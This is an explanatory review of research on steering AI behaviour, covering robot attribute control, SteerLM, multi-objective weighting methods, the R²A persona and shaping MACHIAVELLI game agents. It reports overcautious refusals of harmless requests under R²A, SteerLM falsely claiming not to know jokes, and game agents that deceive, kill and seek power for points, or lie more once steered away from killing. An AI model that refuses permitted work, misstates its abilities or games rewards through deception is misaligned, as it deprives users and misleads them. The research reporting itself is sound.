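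AlignDiff starts with a scorer trained on human comparisons, 4,000 for each of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a more elaborate humanoid. On 800 comparisons kept out of training, the walker's scorer predicted about 92% of the judgments for speed, 93% for torso height, 88% for humanness, and 82% to 83% for stride length and for which leg the robot favoured. Cutting the training set from 3,200 comparisons to 800 lowered accuracy for humanness to 79% but hardly affected the other attributes. People also found humanness harder to judge. Three workers who judged the same 100 pairs all agreed 72% of the time for humanness, compared with 77% to 84% for the other attributes.

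The scorer then labels a much larger collection of behaviour. For the walker, this collection was 3.2 million time steps recorded from 32 policies trained to move at various speeds and heights. A program cut the recordings into short clips, and the scorer rated the strength of each attribute in each clip. These labels make every clip useful, because even a slow shuffle rated 0.2 for speed is an example of what to do when someone asks for speed 0.2.

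The planner is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a clip, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy clip and the clip's attribute strengths. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction. After training, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a plausible movement remains.

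Users often care about only one or two attributes, so the model also needs a way to ignore the others. AlignDiff uses a *mask*, a list with 1 for each attribute the user has specified and 0 for each one left open. Training hides attributes at random so that the model learns to handle partial requests. The network converts each strength into a separate code before applying the mask. This distinguishes a missing attribute from a strength of 0, which for speed means the slowest movement in the dataset. When the team replaced this part with a simpler network that used 0 for missing attributes, the walker's target-matching score fell from 0.621 to 0.544.

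To strengthen the effect of the target, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the request and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

combined prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with request − w × prediction without request

AlignDiff uses a *w* of 1.5. If the model predicts 0.6 for one component of the noise with the request and 0.4 without it, the combined prediction is 2.5 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.9. A larger *w* makes the robot switch behaviour faster, but may produce plans that the robot can't carry out.

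While the robot is operating, the planner generates several candidate plans that all start from the robot's current state. The scorer rates each plan, and the system chooses the one whose strengths are closest to the target on the attributes the user specified. The robot carries out only the first action of that plan and then plans again from its new state, so an early error won't necessarily ruin the rest of the movement.

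### How closely the plans match

Dong and colleagues first measured steering error with the scorer. They gave the robot a random starting state and a random target, let it run, and averaged the errors. Their summary score is the area under a curve showing how many runs fall below each error threshold. A higher score is better, but it has no intuitive meaning because the thresholds are on a logarithmic scale. The curve for the hopper trained on synthetic labels shows that about 90% of runs had an error below 0.1 and about 10% were below 0.02.

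The AlignDiff paper compares its method with three other ways of using the same labelled clips. One imitates the actions in clips with matching attribute strengths, and another predicts the next action from the movement so far. The third, an improved version of Guan and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the scorer. AlignDiff scored highest for all three robots, averaging 0.525 with labels from a script and 0.465 with labels from people. The best alternatives averaged 0.388 and 0.333, respectively.

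The team also rebuilt the original RBA-Global procedure, using the walker's 32 policies as the library. It scored 0.293, compared with 0.445 for the improved version and 0.621 for AlignDiff. The test put the library at a disadvantage because each run began in a random state, and policies trained for one kind of movement behaved erratically outside it.

AlignDiff had much less success with the humanoid, scoring 0.327 with synthetic labels and 0.313 with human ones. It still beat the alternatives, which scored between 0.25 and 0.28, but they failed to learn useful policies, so beating them doesn't show that AlignDiff controlled the humanoid well.

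Bad data also lowered AlignDiff's score. When random movements made up 20% of the walker's dataset, the score fell from 0.634 to 0.559, and at 50% it fell to 0.384.

These numbers warrant caution because the same scorer both picks AlignDiff's plans during a run and grades the result. If it scores stride length incorrectly, selection will favor plans that exploit the error, and the test will mark them as correct. The other methods get labels or rewards from the same scorer, but they don't use it before each action.

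### What people saw

A test with human judges avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and recorded five seconds of movement at each level. They shuffled the three videos and asked people to match each one to the low, middle or high setting. The judges received an explanation of the attribute and could answer "None" for any video they couldn't place. 424 people completed 2,160 questionnaires, which covered 270 sets of videos for each combination of four methods and two label types.

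With AlignDiff, people sorted the three videos correctly 85% of the time when the training labels came from people and 74% of the time when the labels came from a script. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, because three videos have six possible orders. The table compares these results with the scorer's.

| Labels | Robot | AlignDiff: scorer | Best alternative: scorer | AlignDiff: people | Best alternative: people |
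|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Hopper | 0.628 | 0.573 | 85% | 81% |
| Synthetic | Walker | 0.621 | 0.445 | 70% | 49% |
| Synthetic | Humanoid | 0.327 | 0.258 | 66% | 20% |
| Human | Hopper | 0.485 | 0.387 | 95% | 33% |
| Human | Walker | 0.597 | 0.435 | 94% | 59% |
| Human | Humanoid | 0.313 | 0.272 | 66% | 28% |

This is the best evidence in the robotics work that people can see what a setting does. Some of the alternatives did worse than guessing. People sorted the imitation method's videos correctly only 9% of the time with synthetic labels and 7% with human labels, probably because the videos looked so alike that many judges chose "None". Accuracy on humanness, which has no synthetic labels because no script can measure it, was 93% for the walker and 73% for the humanoid.

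The judges only had to put the videos in order, and the levels were far apart. Someone can sort three videos perfectly even if the middle one looks almost the same as the fastest. The team also reports that men and women did about equally well, as did people with and without AI experience, and concludes that the results are reliable. The comparison makes bias tied to gender or AI experience less likely, but it is little evidence of whether the settings match what users expect.

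The scorer gave synthetic labels a higher average than human labels, 0.525 to 0.465, though these two averages probably shouldn't be compared. People, by contrast, sorted more videos correctly with human labels, 85% to 74%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because scripts give cleaner labels and people add intuition, and both may be true.

Each set of labels trains its own scorer, which grades behaviour on a 0-to-1 scale fitted to its own raw scores. If the user asks for speed 0.5 and the hopper moves at 1.2 metres per second, the error is 0.1 under a scorer that rates this speed 0.6, but 0.3 under one that rates it 0.8. The two systems also have different target speeds, because 0.5 corresponds to a different speed on each scale.

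The results for individual robots fit this explanation. Most of the gap between the averages comes from the hopper, whose score fell from 0.628 to 0.485 with human labels. Yet people sorted the hopper's videos better with those labels, 95% to 85%. Two of the three alternative methods also scored much lower on the hopper with human labels, as we would expect if its human-trained scorer were stricter. Noisier human labels could also lower the scores, but it's hard to see why they would make the videos easier to sort.

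Other differences between the two versions could also matter. The hopper's synthetic score came from 10,000 labels and its human score from 4,000. This probably had little effect, because 2,000 synthetic labels gave almost the same score as 10,000 (0.621) and even 500 gave 0.526. The walker's script may have covered fewer attributes, since the simulator directly supplies speed and torso height but not humanness.

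The human test is more trustworthy here because it measures the share of videos sorted correctly, which is the same unit for both types of labels. Human labels helped a lot for the walker and moderately for the hopper, but not for the humanoid, where people sorted 66% of the videos correctly with either type. They probably didn't help there because the planner could hardly make the humanoid walk.

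### Changing the target while the robot moves

Dong and colleagues tested how well each method follows a changing target by running the walker for 800 time steps and changing the target every 200. The requested speed went from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.3875, and the requested torso height from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.35. AlignDiff followed the changes in both quickly, while the other methods moved in roughly the right direction but missed the requested values.

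The speed changes came from typed instructions such as "Please move faster". The system finds the most similar sentence in a stored list to identify the attribute and the direction. A request for more of an attribute moves its setting halfway to 1, and a request for less halves it. (By this rule the last speed should have been 0.4375, so 0.3875 may be a misprint.) Repeated requests for more speed therefore produce smaller and smaller increases, and one request to slow down can undo several of them.

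The team also looked at which speeds and torso heights AlignDiff could produce. It reproduced the range in the dataset and filled in gaps between the behaviours there, which suggests that it can interpolate, for example by walking at a speed between those of two policies it learned from. The plots treat speed and height separately, so they can't show whether AlignDiff also handles new combinations of the two.

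In another demonstration, a person steered the walker through two tasks it had not been trained for, crossing gaps and avoiding obstacles. The person watched the robot, decided how to get past each obstacle, and adjusted its speed, torso height and stride length, making it squat to get under an obstacle or take a longer stride over a gap. The walker completed both tasks, but Dong and colleagues do not report the number of attempts or a success rate. The demonstration shows that a few attribute controls can be enough for an attentive person to guide a robot through a task it was not trained for.

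AlignDiff is slow. It took 0.286 seconds to choose each action with its usual ten rounds of noise removal. The videos shown to crowd workers ran at 30 time steps per second, and at that rate a robot needs a new action every 0.03 seconds. Five rounds cut the time to 0.145 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, and three cut it to 0.089 seconds but lowered the score from 0.628 to 0.587. Newer hardware would help, but at the reported speeds even the fastest version was too slow to run the walker in real time.

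### Giving old experience new scores

AlignDiff learns from recordings made by other agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead gathers its own experience, and learning a separate behaviour for every target could take a lot of practice. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the practice needed by letting the agent practise under one reward and learn from the same experience under many rewards.

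The method works when a reward combines several components, such as forward progress and the effort spent on moving. Normally the agent stores each step with its total reward. Here it stores the components separately, so that a program can later recombine them with different weights.

Suppose a step scores 2 for progress and −1 for effort. If progress has weight 1 and effort has weight 0.5, the reward is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. If the weight on effort is 2 instead, the reward is 2 − 2, or 0. The step is worth taking when the goal is speed but not when it is saving energy, and the agent can learn from both rewards without taking the step again.

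During training, both the policy and the network that estimates future reward receive the weights as an extra input. Half of the updates use the original weights and half use alternatives. One version creates the alternatives by multiplying each weight by a random number from 0.25 to 4. Another uses the rewards for related tasks, such as standing and walking when the main task is running. The method requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, which can learn about one behaviour from actions the agent chose while pursuing another.

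Nauman and colleagues tested steering on three simulated bodies. They asked a running cheetah for different speeds, a hopper for different heights, and a walking humanoid for more or less effort, with the weight on effort ranging from 1/16 to 16 times its original value. Changing the input changed the behaviour without further training, whereas an ordinary agent kept doing what it had learned. The user controlled levels in the cheetah and hopper tests, because each alternative reward was highest at a particular speed or height, and weights in the humanoid test.

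A broader comparison measured performance as the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. The table shows the results for alternative rewards. PCC is an existing method for training an agent on several objectives.

| Simulated body | Ordinary agent | Reward-conditioned agent | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 240 | 633 | 797 |
| Dog | 162 | 324 | 230 |
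| Humanoid | 48 | 130 | 136 |

Reward conditioning at least doubled the ordinary agent's performance on alternative rewards, though PCC did clearly better than reward conditioning for the walker and slightly better for the humanoid. On the original reward, the reward-conditioned agent scored higher than both, with 154 on the humanoid tasks compared with 99 for the ordinary agent and 138 for PCC. Training on the extra rewards seems to have helped the agent with the original one too. Reward conditioning made training updates only about 10% slower.

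Rescoring can't give an agent experience of behaviours it hasn't tried. A cheetah that practises only running fast, for example, will have little experience of creeping. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviours may need extra exploration. They also have no general way to predict which alternative rewards will help each other and which will interfere. When they took agents trained on one humanoid task and trained them on another, reward conditioning improved the results for 74% of the 54 task pairs but not the rest.

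For attribute steering, the more serious limitation is that designers write the components. Speed, height and effort are quantities a simulator can measure, and no human judge decides what counts as fast. A user who wants a "softer" walk depends on a designer having included a component close to softness.

In principle, an attribute scorer could supply that component, and Nauman and colleagues say that their idea could extend to learned rewards. Guan and colleagues' scorer seems easier to use because it scores each state separately, so a program could store the softness score beside the measured speed. AlignDiff's scorer rates whole clips without showing how much each step contributed. With either scorer, a request for softness 0.7 would need a reward that is highest at 0.7, not just a larger weight on softness.

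### Qualities that depend on the observer

Studies of robot motion suggest that designers could write formulas for some of the other qualities people see in movement, but that these formulas would be less obvious than one might expect.

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), people judged a robot that moved at different speeds, with and without pauses. Pausing made it seem less competent and much less confident. Moving faster made it seem more confident, though this effect was smaller than that of pausing. Speed hardly affected how competent it seemed, so a designer who assumed that "competent" meant "fast" would build a control that mostly changed how confident the robot looked. Some viewers thought the robot was pausing to plan or to find something, which isn't necessarily a bad impression to give.

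The same gesture can also mean different things in different tasks. In *ELEGNT* (2025), people watched a non-humanoid robot perform tasks with purely functional movements or with expressive ones added. One participant read a forward lean and tilted head as curiosity about the person's work. Another thought the robot "seemed to struggle" when it stretched toward a note before reporting that it had failed. A formula that rewards reaching forward would treat these movements much the same. Many participants found the purely functional robot boring, and one called it "kinda creepy" because it stayed so still during a conversation that it seemed to stare. But another warned that people would grow impatient if the extra movement slowed the task down, so even users who like an expressive robot would probably want to adjust how expressive it is.

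A scorer trained on people's judgments could learn some of these patterns without a formula, as long as its input included the task. It would need far more judgments than such studies usually collect. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a real robot arm and rated its confidence, hesitation and rushedness on five-point scales. Each person compared 12 pairs of motions, making 120 comparisons in total. That may be enough to detect a large average effect of timing, but AlignDiff used 4,000 comparisons for each robot, and its accuracy on humanness was noticeably lower with 800.

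## How does a language model learn to write to requested scores?

Developers can train a language model to follow a target by including the target in its input text. CTRL, a model from 2019, did this with *control codes* that named a passage's source, such as a web address or a section of the discussion site Reddit. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such labels help. Without one, a model has to infer the source from the words so far, and a few Reddit-like sentences can lead it to write like Reddit. A code specifies the source in advance, but it only names a kind of text, so users can't request a score with it, such as 7 out of 9 for humour.

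### SteerLM's four steps

SteerLM replaced source labels with scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, describe four steps. (This is Yi Dong of Nvidia, not the Dong of AlignDiff.)

The team first trained an attribute scorer on Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations in which people had labelled the answers. They kept seven of its 13 attributes and converted the labels to whole numbers from 0 to 9, which allows ten million possible settings. The scorer is itself a language model. It reads a prompt and an answer, then writes a line of seven scores that begins like this:

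quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9

The other four scores are for creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness.

In the second step, the scorer relabelled the Open Assistant answers, which evened out differences between strict and lenient raters. It also labelled 348,600 conversations from an Anthropic dataset that had no attribute labels, so the team got far more training data without paying more raters.

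The third step trained a fresh copy of the base model to write each answer, given the prompt and the line of scores:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *v* is the line of scores, and *yₜ* is the next piece of the answer. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, except that *v* is part of the input.

Suppose half the answers to "Tell me a joke" in the training data are a joke scored 9 for humour, and the other half are a refusal scored 0. A model that ignores the scores can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that uses the scores to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The model learns to follow the scores only because doing so lowers its loss. If nearly every answer in the data had a toxicity of 0, using the toxicity score would hardly lower the loss, and the model would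 learn little about what a toxicity of 9 means.

In the last step, the team listed the score combinations in the data that had the highest quality, and had the model answer training prompts under combinations drawn from that list. The scorer rated these new answers, and the model trained again on each answer with the scores it actually received. If the model was asked for humour 9 and wrote something the scorer rated 4, the answer became an example of humour 4.

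### Better answers, by the standards of 2023

The following table shows how much each addition improved the answers. GPT-4 graded responses to 80 questions, and the percentages compare each model's total with that of ChatGPT-3.5. The rows are cumulative.

| Version of SteerLM | Share of ChatGPT-3.5's score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without attribute scores | 79.7% |
| With human scores | 96.2% |
| With a subset of 3,400 high-quality answers | 98.1% |
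| With predicted scores in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| With the Anthropic conversations and a small set about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| With the model's own scored answers | 104.2% |

Adding scores gave the largest gain, 16.5 points. This makes sense because ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good and bad answers alike, while a model trained with scores can learn from both and then produce good ones on request. Predicted scores added 4.6 points over the row above them.

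GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, while ChatGPT-3.5's averaged 1,193. The team therefore asked 12 volunteers with university education and coding experience to rank answers without knowing which model wrote them. SteerLM came first again, with an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the judge.

GPT-4's bias may have been larger than Dong and colleagues suggest. They conclude it was slight because SteerLM's lead over its closest rival fell only from 74 points in GPT-4's ratings to 59 in the human ratings, on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. But the closest rival was a different model in each test, and SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 alone fell from 116 points to 59. The human ratings also had wide, overlapping margins of error.

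These results are dated, since ChatGPT-3.5 is long obsolete. They also don't test steering, because SteerLM produced every answer with the same target scores, 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute.

### Turning the settings up

The steering tests were much smaller. For toxicity, the team ran 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour at each of four settings. A separate toxicity classifier, Perspective API, rated the answers from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.063 at setting 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9.

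The order is right, but the range is tiny. Moving the control from one end to the other raised measured toxicity by 0.04, and more than half of that came in the first third of the scale. A possible explanation is that the training data had few very toxic answers. The averages could also conceal a handful of vicious answers among many mild ones. In either case, a game developer who set a villain's toxicity to 9 would usually get something quite polite. (Many people would be happy with this failure, but it's still a failure of the control.)

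SteerLM's humour setting changed replies abruptly for one prompt and more gradually for another. Asked for a joke, the model replied "I don't know any jokes" at settings of 6 or below and told one at 9. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list of activities at settings from 0 to 3, added a remark about brushing your teeth at 6, and suggested "spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

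The refusal is also false, since the same model tells a joke when humour is set to 9. Dong and colleagues present it as useful for chatbots that need to stay formal, but a formal chatbot could decline without claiming ignorance. Two prompts are too few to show how often lower humour settings made SteerLM less truthful or less helpful.

A newer test suggests that a list of scores is not a particularly strong way to steer a model. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on conversations that each expressed a requested concept. One version received the request as a plain instruction and another as a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. The plain instruction produced more of the requested concept, as rated by an AI judge.

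The team's own model, Mancelle, ranked between the two. It extends control codes by learning 844 features from the start of training through a separate input that the text can't alter. But all these comparisons measured how strongly a concept appeared, not whether a request for level 6 produced a 6, so plain instructions may still be a poor way to get a specific amount of something even if they are the strongest way to get more of it.

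### Asking for priorities

Users can also request scores that no answer could have. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking SteerLM to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and almost no verbosity. Such a summary may not exist, in which case the model's training has not taught it which request to relax. With the paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), users specify a weight for each attribute instead of a score.

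A DPA request is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. The negative weight means shorter is better. Suppose one summary scores 8 for helpfulness and 9 for verbosity, and another scores 7 and 4. The first summary's total is 0.8 × 8 − 0.6 × 9 = 1.0, and the second's is 3.2, so the second ranks higher. If the user changes −0.6 to 0.6, the totals become 11.8 and 8.0, and the longer summary ranks higher.

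To train the model, DPA draws a prompt and a set of attribute weights at random, has the model write several answers, and scores them with a separate reward model trained partly on Nvidia's HelpSteer ratings. It fine-tunes the model on the answer with the highest weighted total, with the weights included in the prompt, then repeats the process with the improved model. Because the model wrote every answer it is trained on, DPA never trains it toward an impossible target.

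*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a weight for each objective, then uses a formula to convert the weights into scores for the prompt. With two objectives, any weight of at least 0.5 becomes a request for the highest score in the training data. A lower weight *w* becomes a request for a score a fraction 2*w* of the way from the lowest to the highest. A user who weights humour 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3 thus asks for the top humour score and a helpfulness score 60% of the way up.

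With equal weights, RiC requests the top score on both attributes, which may be the sort of impossible request that DPA avoids. But requesting 70% and 30% in the first example and 50% of each in the second gave worse results, so it seems better to request scores that are too high than middling ones. RiC also generates extra training answers near the best attainable combinations of scores, because the original data contained few such answers.

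RiC's main attraction was that it took less compute to train. It needed 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five separate models trained with reinforcement learning, one for each weighting of the objectives. Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and blends their parameters, needed 623. RiC also reached better combinations of scores than either method.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), also from 2024, can feed the weights into a language model's attention layers, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. These layers determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Changing the weights then changes the computation directly, so the model doesn't have to learn what "0.7" means as text. Another version of CLP writes the weights in the prompt, and later researchers have used it as a baseline.

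### The 2026 successors

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem from the walking-robot calculation, where a small change in weight can flip the best policy from one extreme to the other. It first demonstrates its method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), in a game where an agent either fishes or gathers wood. In agents trained on a weighted sum of the two, one objective usually dominated. MOC trained a single agent whose mix of fish and wood closely followed the requested weights.

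MOC adds a penalty to the usual weighted sum of rewards. If a user requests 0.7 and 0.3 for two rewards, the penalty grows as the model's average rewards move away from those values. The same numbers are also the weights in the sum. When a reward is above its requested value, the penalty can push it down while the weighted sum still pushes it up.

He and colleagues tested MOC on language models, with humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order, to measure whether changing the weights put the results in the right order. MOC scored 1.00 for both pairs, while RiC averaged 0.85. MOC also gave good results at weights between those used in training. Reward models did all the grading, and the team acknowledges that human judges would provide stronger evidence.

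A control can also order its outputs perfectly and be nearly useless. If humour rises only very slightly with each of eleven settings, Kendall's tau is 1, but no user will notice the difference. The range of the results therefore matters too, and it can be very small, as in SteerLM's toxicity test.

The best recent evidence on range comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an *adapter*, a small set of parameters added to a base model that stays fixed. With two objectives, the model's parameters are:

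base + c × (λ₁ × adapter 1 + λ₂ × adapter 2)

The user's weights are λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to 1, and *c* is a constant. During training, the program picks weights, mixes the adapters accordingly, and has the model write a group of answers to one prompt. It scores each answer on both objectives relative to the rest of the group, then combines the two scores using the same weights.

An answer might be one standard deviation above the group's average for helpfulness and half a standard deviation below it for harmlessness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its combined score is 0.7 − 0.15, or 0.55, so training makes such answers more likely. With the weights swapped, the score is 0.3 − 0.35, or −0.05, so training makes such answers slightly less likely.

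The next table shows how far average scores moved across eleven settings of Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model. The last two rows show versions of LambdaMix whose training varied only the adapter mix or only the reward weights.

| Method | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| CLP with weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Only the adapter mix varied | 0.12 | 0.11 |
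| Only the reward weights varied | 0.14 | 0.17 |

LambdaMix had at least five times the range of CLP's prompt version, which was the most responsive of the four other conditioned methods on this model. MOC was among them. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, MOC did much better and came fairly close, with ranges of 0.58 and 0.30 to LambdaMix's 0.79 and 0.32. (Karouzos and Aletras rebuilt the rival methods for their own training setup, and people tend to tune their own method most carefully.)

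The last two rows show that the control works only if each adapter mix is trained with its matching reward weights. If the mix varies but the reward weights stay fixed, every mix learns similar behaviour. If training uses a single mix while the reward weights vary, the adapters never learn to produce different behaviour when the user changes the mix.

A method with a wide range can still have *reversals*, steps where raising an objective's weight lowers its average score. Across the eleven settings, LambdaMix had one reversal and CLP's prompt version had five. In a test that combined maths problems with instructions about format and wording, the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, had none. As the weight on accuracy rose, accuracy climbed from 47% to 95% and compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. But when the same model rewrote comments to hide personal details, five of the eleven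 settings gave identical scores, so changing the weight over that stretch had no measurable effect.

Averages can also be misleading about a single answer. Karouzos and Aletras show three responses to a question about manipulative marketing techniques. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies, and the response scored 10.6 for harmlessness. The harmlessness score was 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness and lowest, at 5.8, with equal weights.

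LambdaMix is promising as a control for two competing priorities, the only case Karouzos and Aletras tested. Its inputs are weights, so users can't request a specific score, such as 7 for humour. Users could also set the weight on harmlessness to zero, so its designers recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. In 2023, Dong and colleagues similarly suggested letting most SteerLM users change only some of the attributes.

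### A persona with no setting

All these methods apply the same setting to every prompt. This is fine for warmth or verbosity, but some qualities depend on the situation. A good assistant asks a question only when it lacks necessary information. A higher setting for "asks questions" would make it ask more often when it needs to, but also when it could simply do the task.

In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a conditional habit directly. They wrote a persona called the Accountable Professional, with four rules: ask for missing information, admit when a task is impossible, challenge false premises, and change position only for better evidence. Each rule has a counterpart, such as answering directly when the information is sufficient.

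Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples that describe the persona, explain when each rule applies, and show complete tasks done in the persona's manner. In the second stage, the model gets ordinary-looking tasks without the description, and is rewarded for choosing the right kind of action and carrying it out well. After this, the model adopts the persona by default.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with putting the persona's description in the prompt. The prompt improved Qwen3-8B on six of 12 tests and made it worse on the other six. R²A improved it on ten. The results for clarifying questions show why the prompt was so uneven:

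| Version of Qwen3-8B | Answers when it has enough information | Asks when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Persona in the prompt | 54.5% | 82.2% |
| Second training stage only | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Both training stages (R²A) | 77.3% | 85.1% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions whether or not it needed to, while the model trained with rewards alone never asked any. R²A made the model better both at asking when it needed to and at not asking when it didn't, so learning the rules first seems to have prevented the rewards from pushing the model to one extreme. However, R²A also roughly doubled needless refusals. On a test of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, the R²A model refused 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the original model and 70% with the prompt.

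The team also tried 165 versions of the prompt that varied how strongly the model should intervene. Versions that made the model intervene more often when needed generally also made it interfere more often when it shouldn't. None matched R²A's combination of 75% success where intervention was needed and 82% where it wasn't. The comparison slightly favors R²A because it had trained on tasks built around the same rules, and someone might write a better prompt than any of the 165.

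R²A offers no control over the persona after training. A user who finds the Accountable Professional tiresome has no setting to change it, and a developer who wants a different persona has to write new examples and train again. R²A deliberately makes a persona appear without a request, which happened by accident when OpenAI's goblins spread from the Nerdy persona into ordinary answers. This is useful when everyone should get the same behaviour, such as admitting that a task is impossible, but it is a poor substitute for a warmth control because people want different amounts of warmth.

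## Can a finished model be steered without retraining?

The conditioned policies described so far need training with targets, so a developer who already has an agent trained for one reward would have to retrain it. The developer could instead leave the agent's parameters unchanged and intervene while it runs, either by changing which of the available options it picks or by changing the numbers inside the network as it computes. Both approaches still require training, but only of a small add-on.

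### Shifting an agent's choices

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. The benchmark has more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for behaviour such as deception, stealing and killing. The games often award points for such behaviour, so an agent trained only to score points learns to do it often.

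The team trained one agent for each of ten test games, rewarding it only for points. They also trained a classifier for each attribute on crowd workers' labels from other games, leaving out cases where the workers disagreed. Each classifier takes a scene and a possible action, and scores how likely the action is to show the attribute.

During play, a program mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_attribute(a)

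P_game comes from the agent's estimates of the points each action will lead to, and P_attribute comes from the classifier. The mixing parameter α runs from 0, where the agent plays as trained, to 1, where only the classifier matters. The softmax function turns each list of scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. To reduce an attribute, the program reverses the sign of the classifier's scores, so the action with the least of the attribute gets the highest probability.

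In an example scene from Mujtaba and colleagues, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies but leave him alive. Suppose the agent gives killing him a probability of 0.90, and the classifier for killing scores the two actions 2 and −1. Softmax turns the negated scores, −2 and 1, into probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. With α at 0.5, the probability of killing him is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.48. It would be 0.73 with α at 0.2 and 0.22 with α at 0.8.

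This formula can make actions less likely but can't forbid them. If the agent is certain of an action and α is 0.8, the action keeps at least a 20% chance however badly the classifier rates it. To ban an action, a developer would have to remove it from the list.

### Points against violations

The table shows the trade-off between this control and points scored in the game. Points are a percentage of those available. Violations and power-seeking are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100. Each shaped agent targeted one attribute, and the results are averaged across these agents.

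| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Shaped, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 90 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

The "artificial conscience", an earlier method, works during training by subtracting a penalty from the agent's estimate of an action's value whenever a classifier rates the action as harmful enough. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method does better on ethical behaviour, which is true at the higher values of α. But at α = 0.2, the two methods have about the same number of violations, and the agent trained with a conscience earns far more points. This is probably because an agent that trains with the penalty can look for other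 ways to earn points, while a shaped agent still follows its old plan and the shaping repeatedly interrupts it.

Shaping is better for targeting a particular attribute. Deception fell to 79 with α at 0.5 and killing fell to 50 with α at 1, compared with 98 and 102 for the agent with a conscience. Changing the target also takes no training, whereas the conscience has to be part of each agent's training from the start. Combining the methods didn't help much overall. At α = 0.2, shaping the agent with a conscience cut its points from 27.7 to 18.3 but its violations only from 106 to 104.

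The big drop in violations at α = 0.2 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it seems to come from the mixing, whichever way the classifier pushes. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the points-only agent *toward* each attribute instead of away from it, total violations still fell from 162 to 108. If the classifier rates two actions as equally harmless, it gives each a probability of 50%. This makes the agent play more randomly, and random play scores 100 on this measure.

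The gap between the two directions is a better measure of control. For deception, the agent scored 92 when steered away and 111 when steered toward it with α at 0.2, a gap of 19. At 0.8, it scored 71 and 159, a gap of 88. So the control does work on the attribute it targets, but it's strong only at settings where the agent barely outscores a random player. (The same control can also undo ethical training that an agent already has, so it matters who can set it.)

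The classifiers may account for some of the lost points. On average they detected 90% of the actions that showed an attribute, but violations are rare, so they also raised many false alarms. Judging by their reported scores, only about one in nine actions flagged for killing involved it. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they usually make the agent more cautious, and because missing a real violation is worse. The fairness classifier was the weakest, with an accuracy of 67%, and fairness violations were among the hardest to reduce.

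Ten games are also a small sample, and results varied greatly between them. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money were not statistically significant.

### What else moved

Steering an agent away from killing tended to reduce physical harm, stealing and power-seeking too, but deception and spying increased. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the increase to how the games are written, because scenes often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. An agent that stops killing people may lie to them instead, and a developer who only counts killings would miss the increase in lying.

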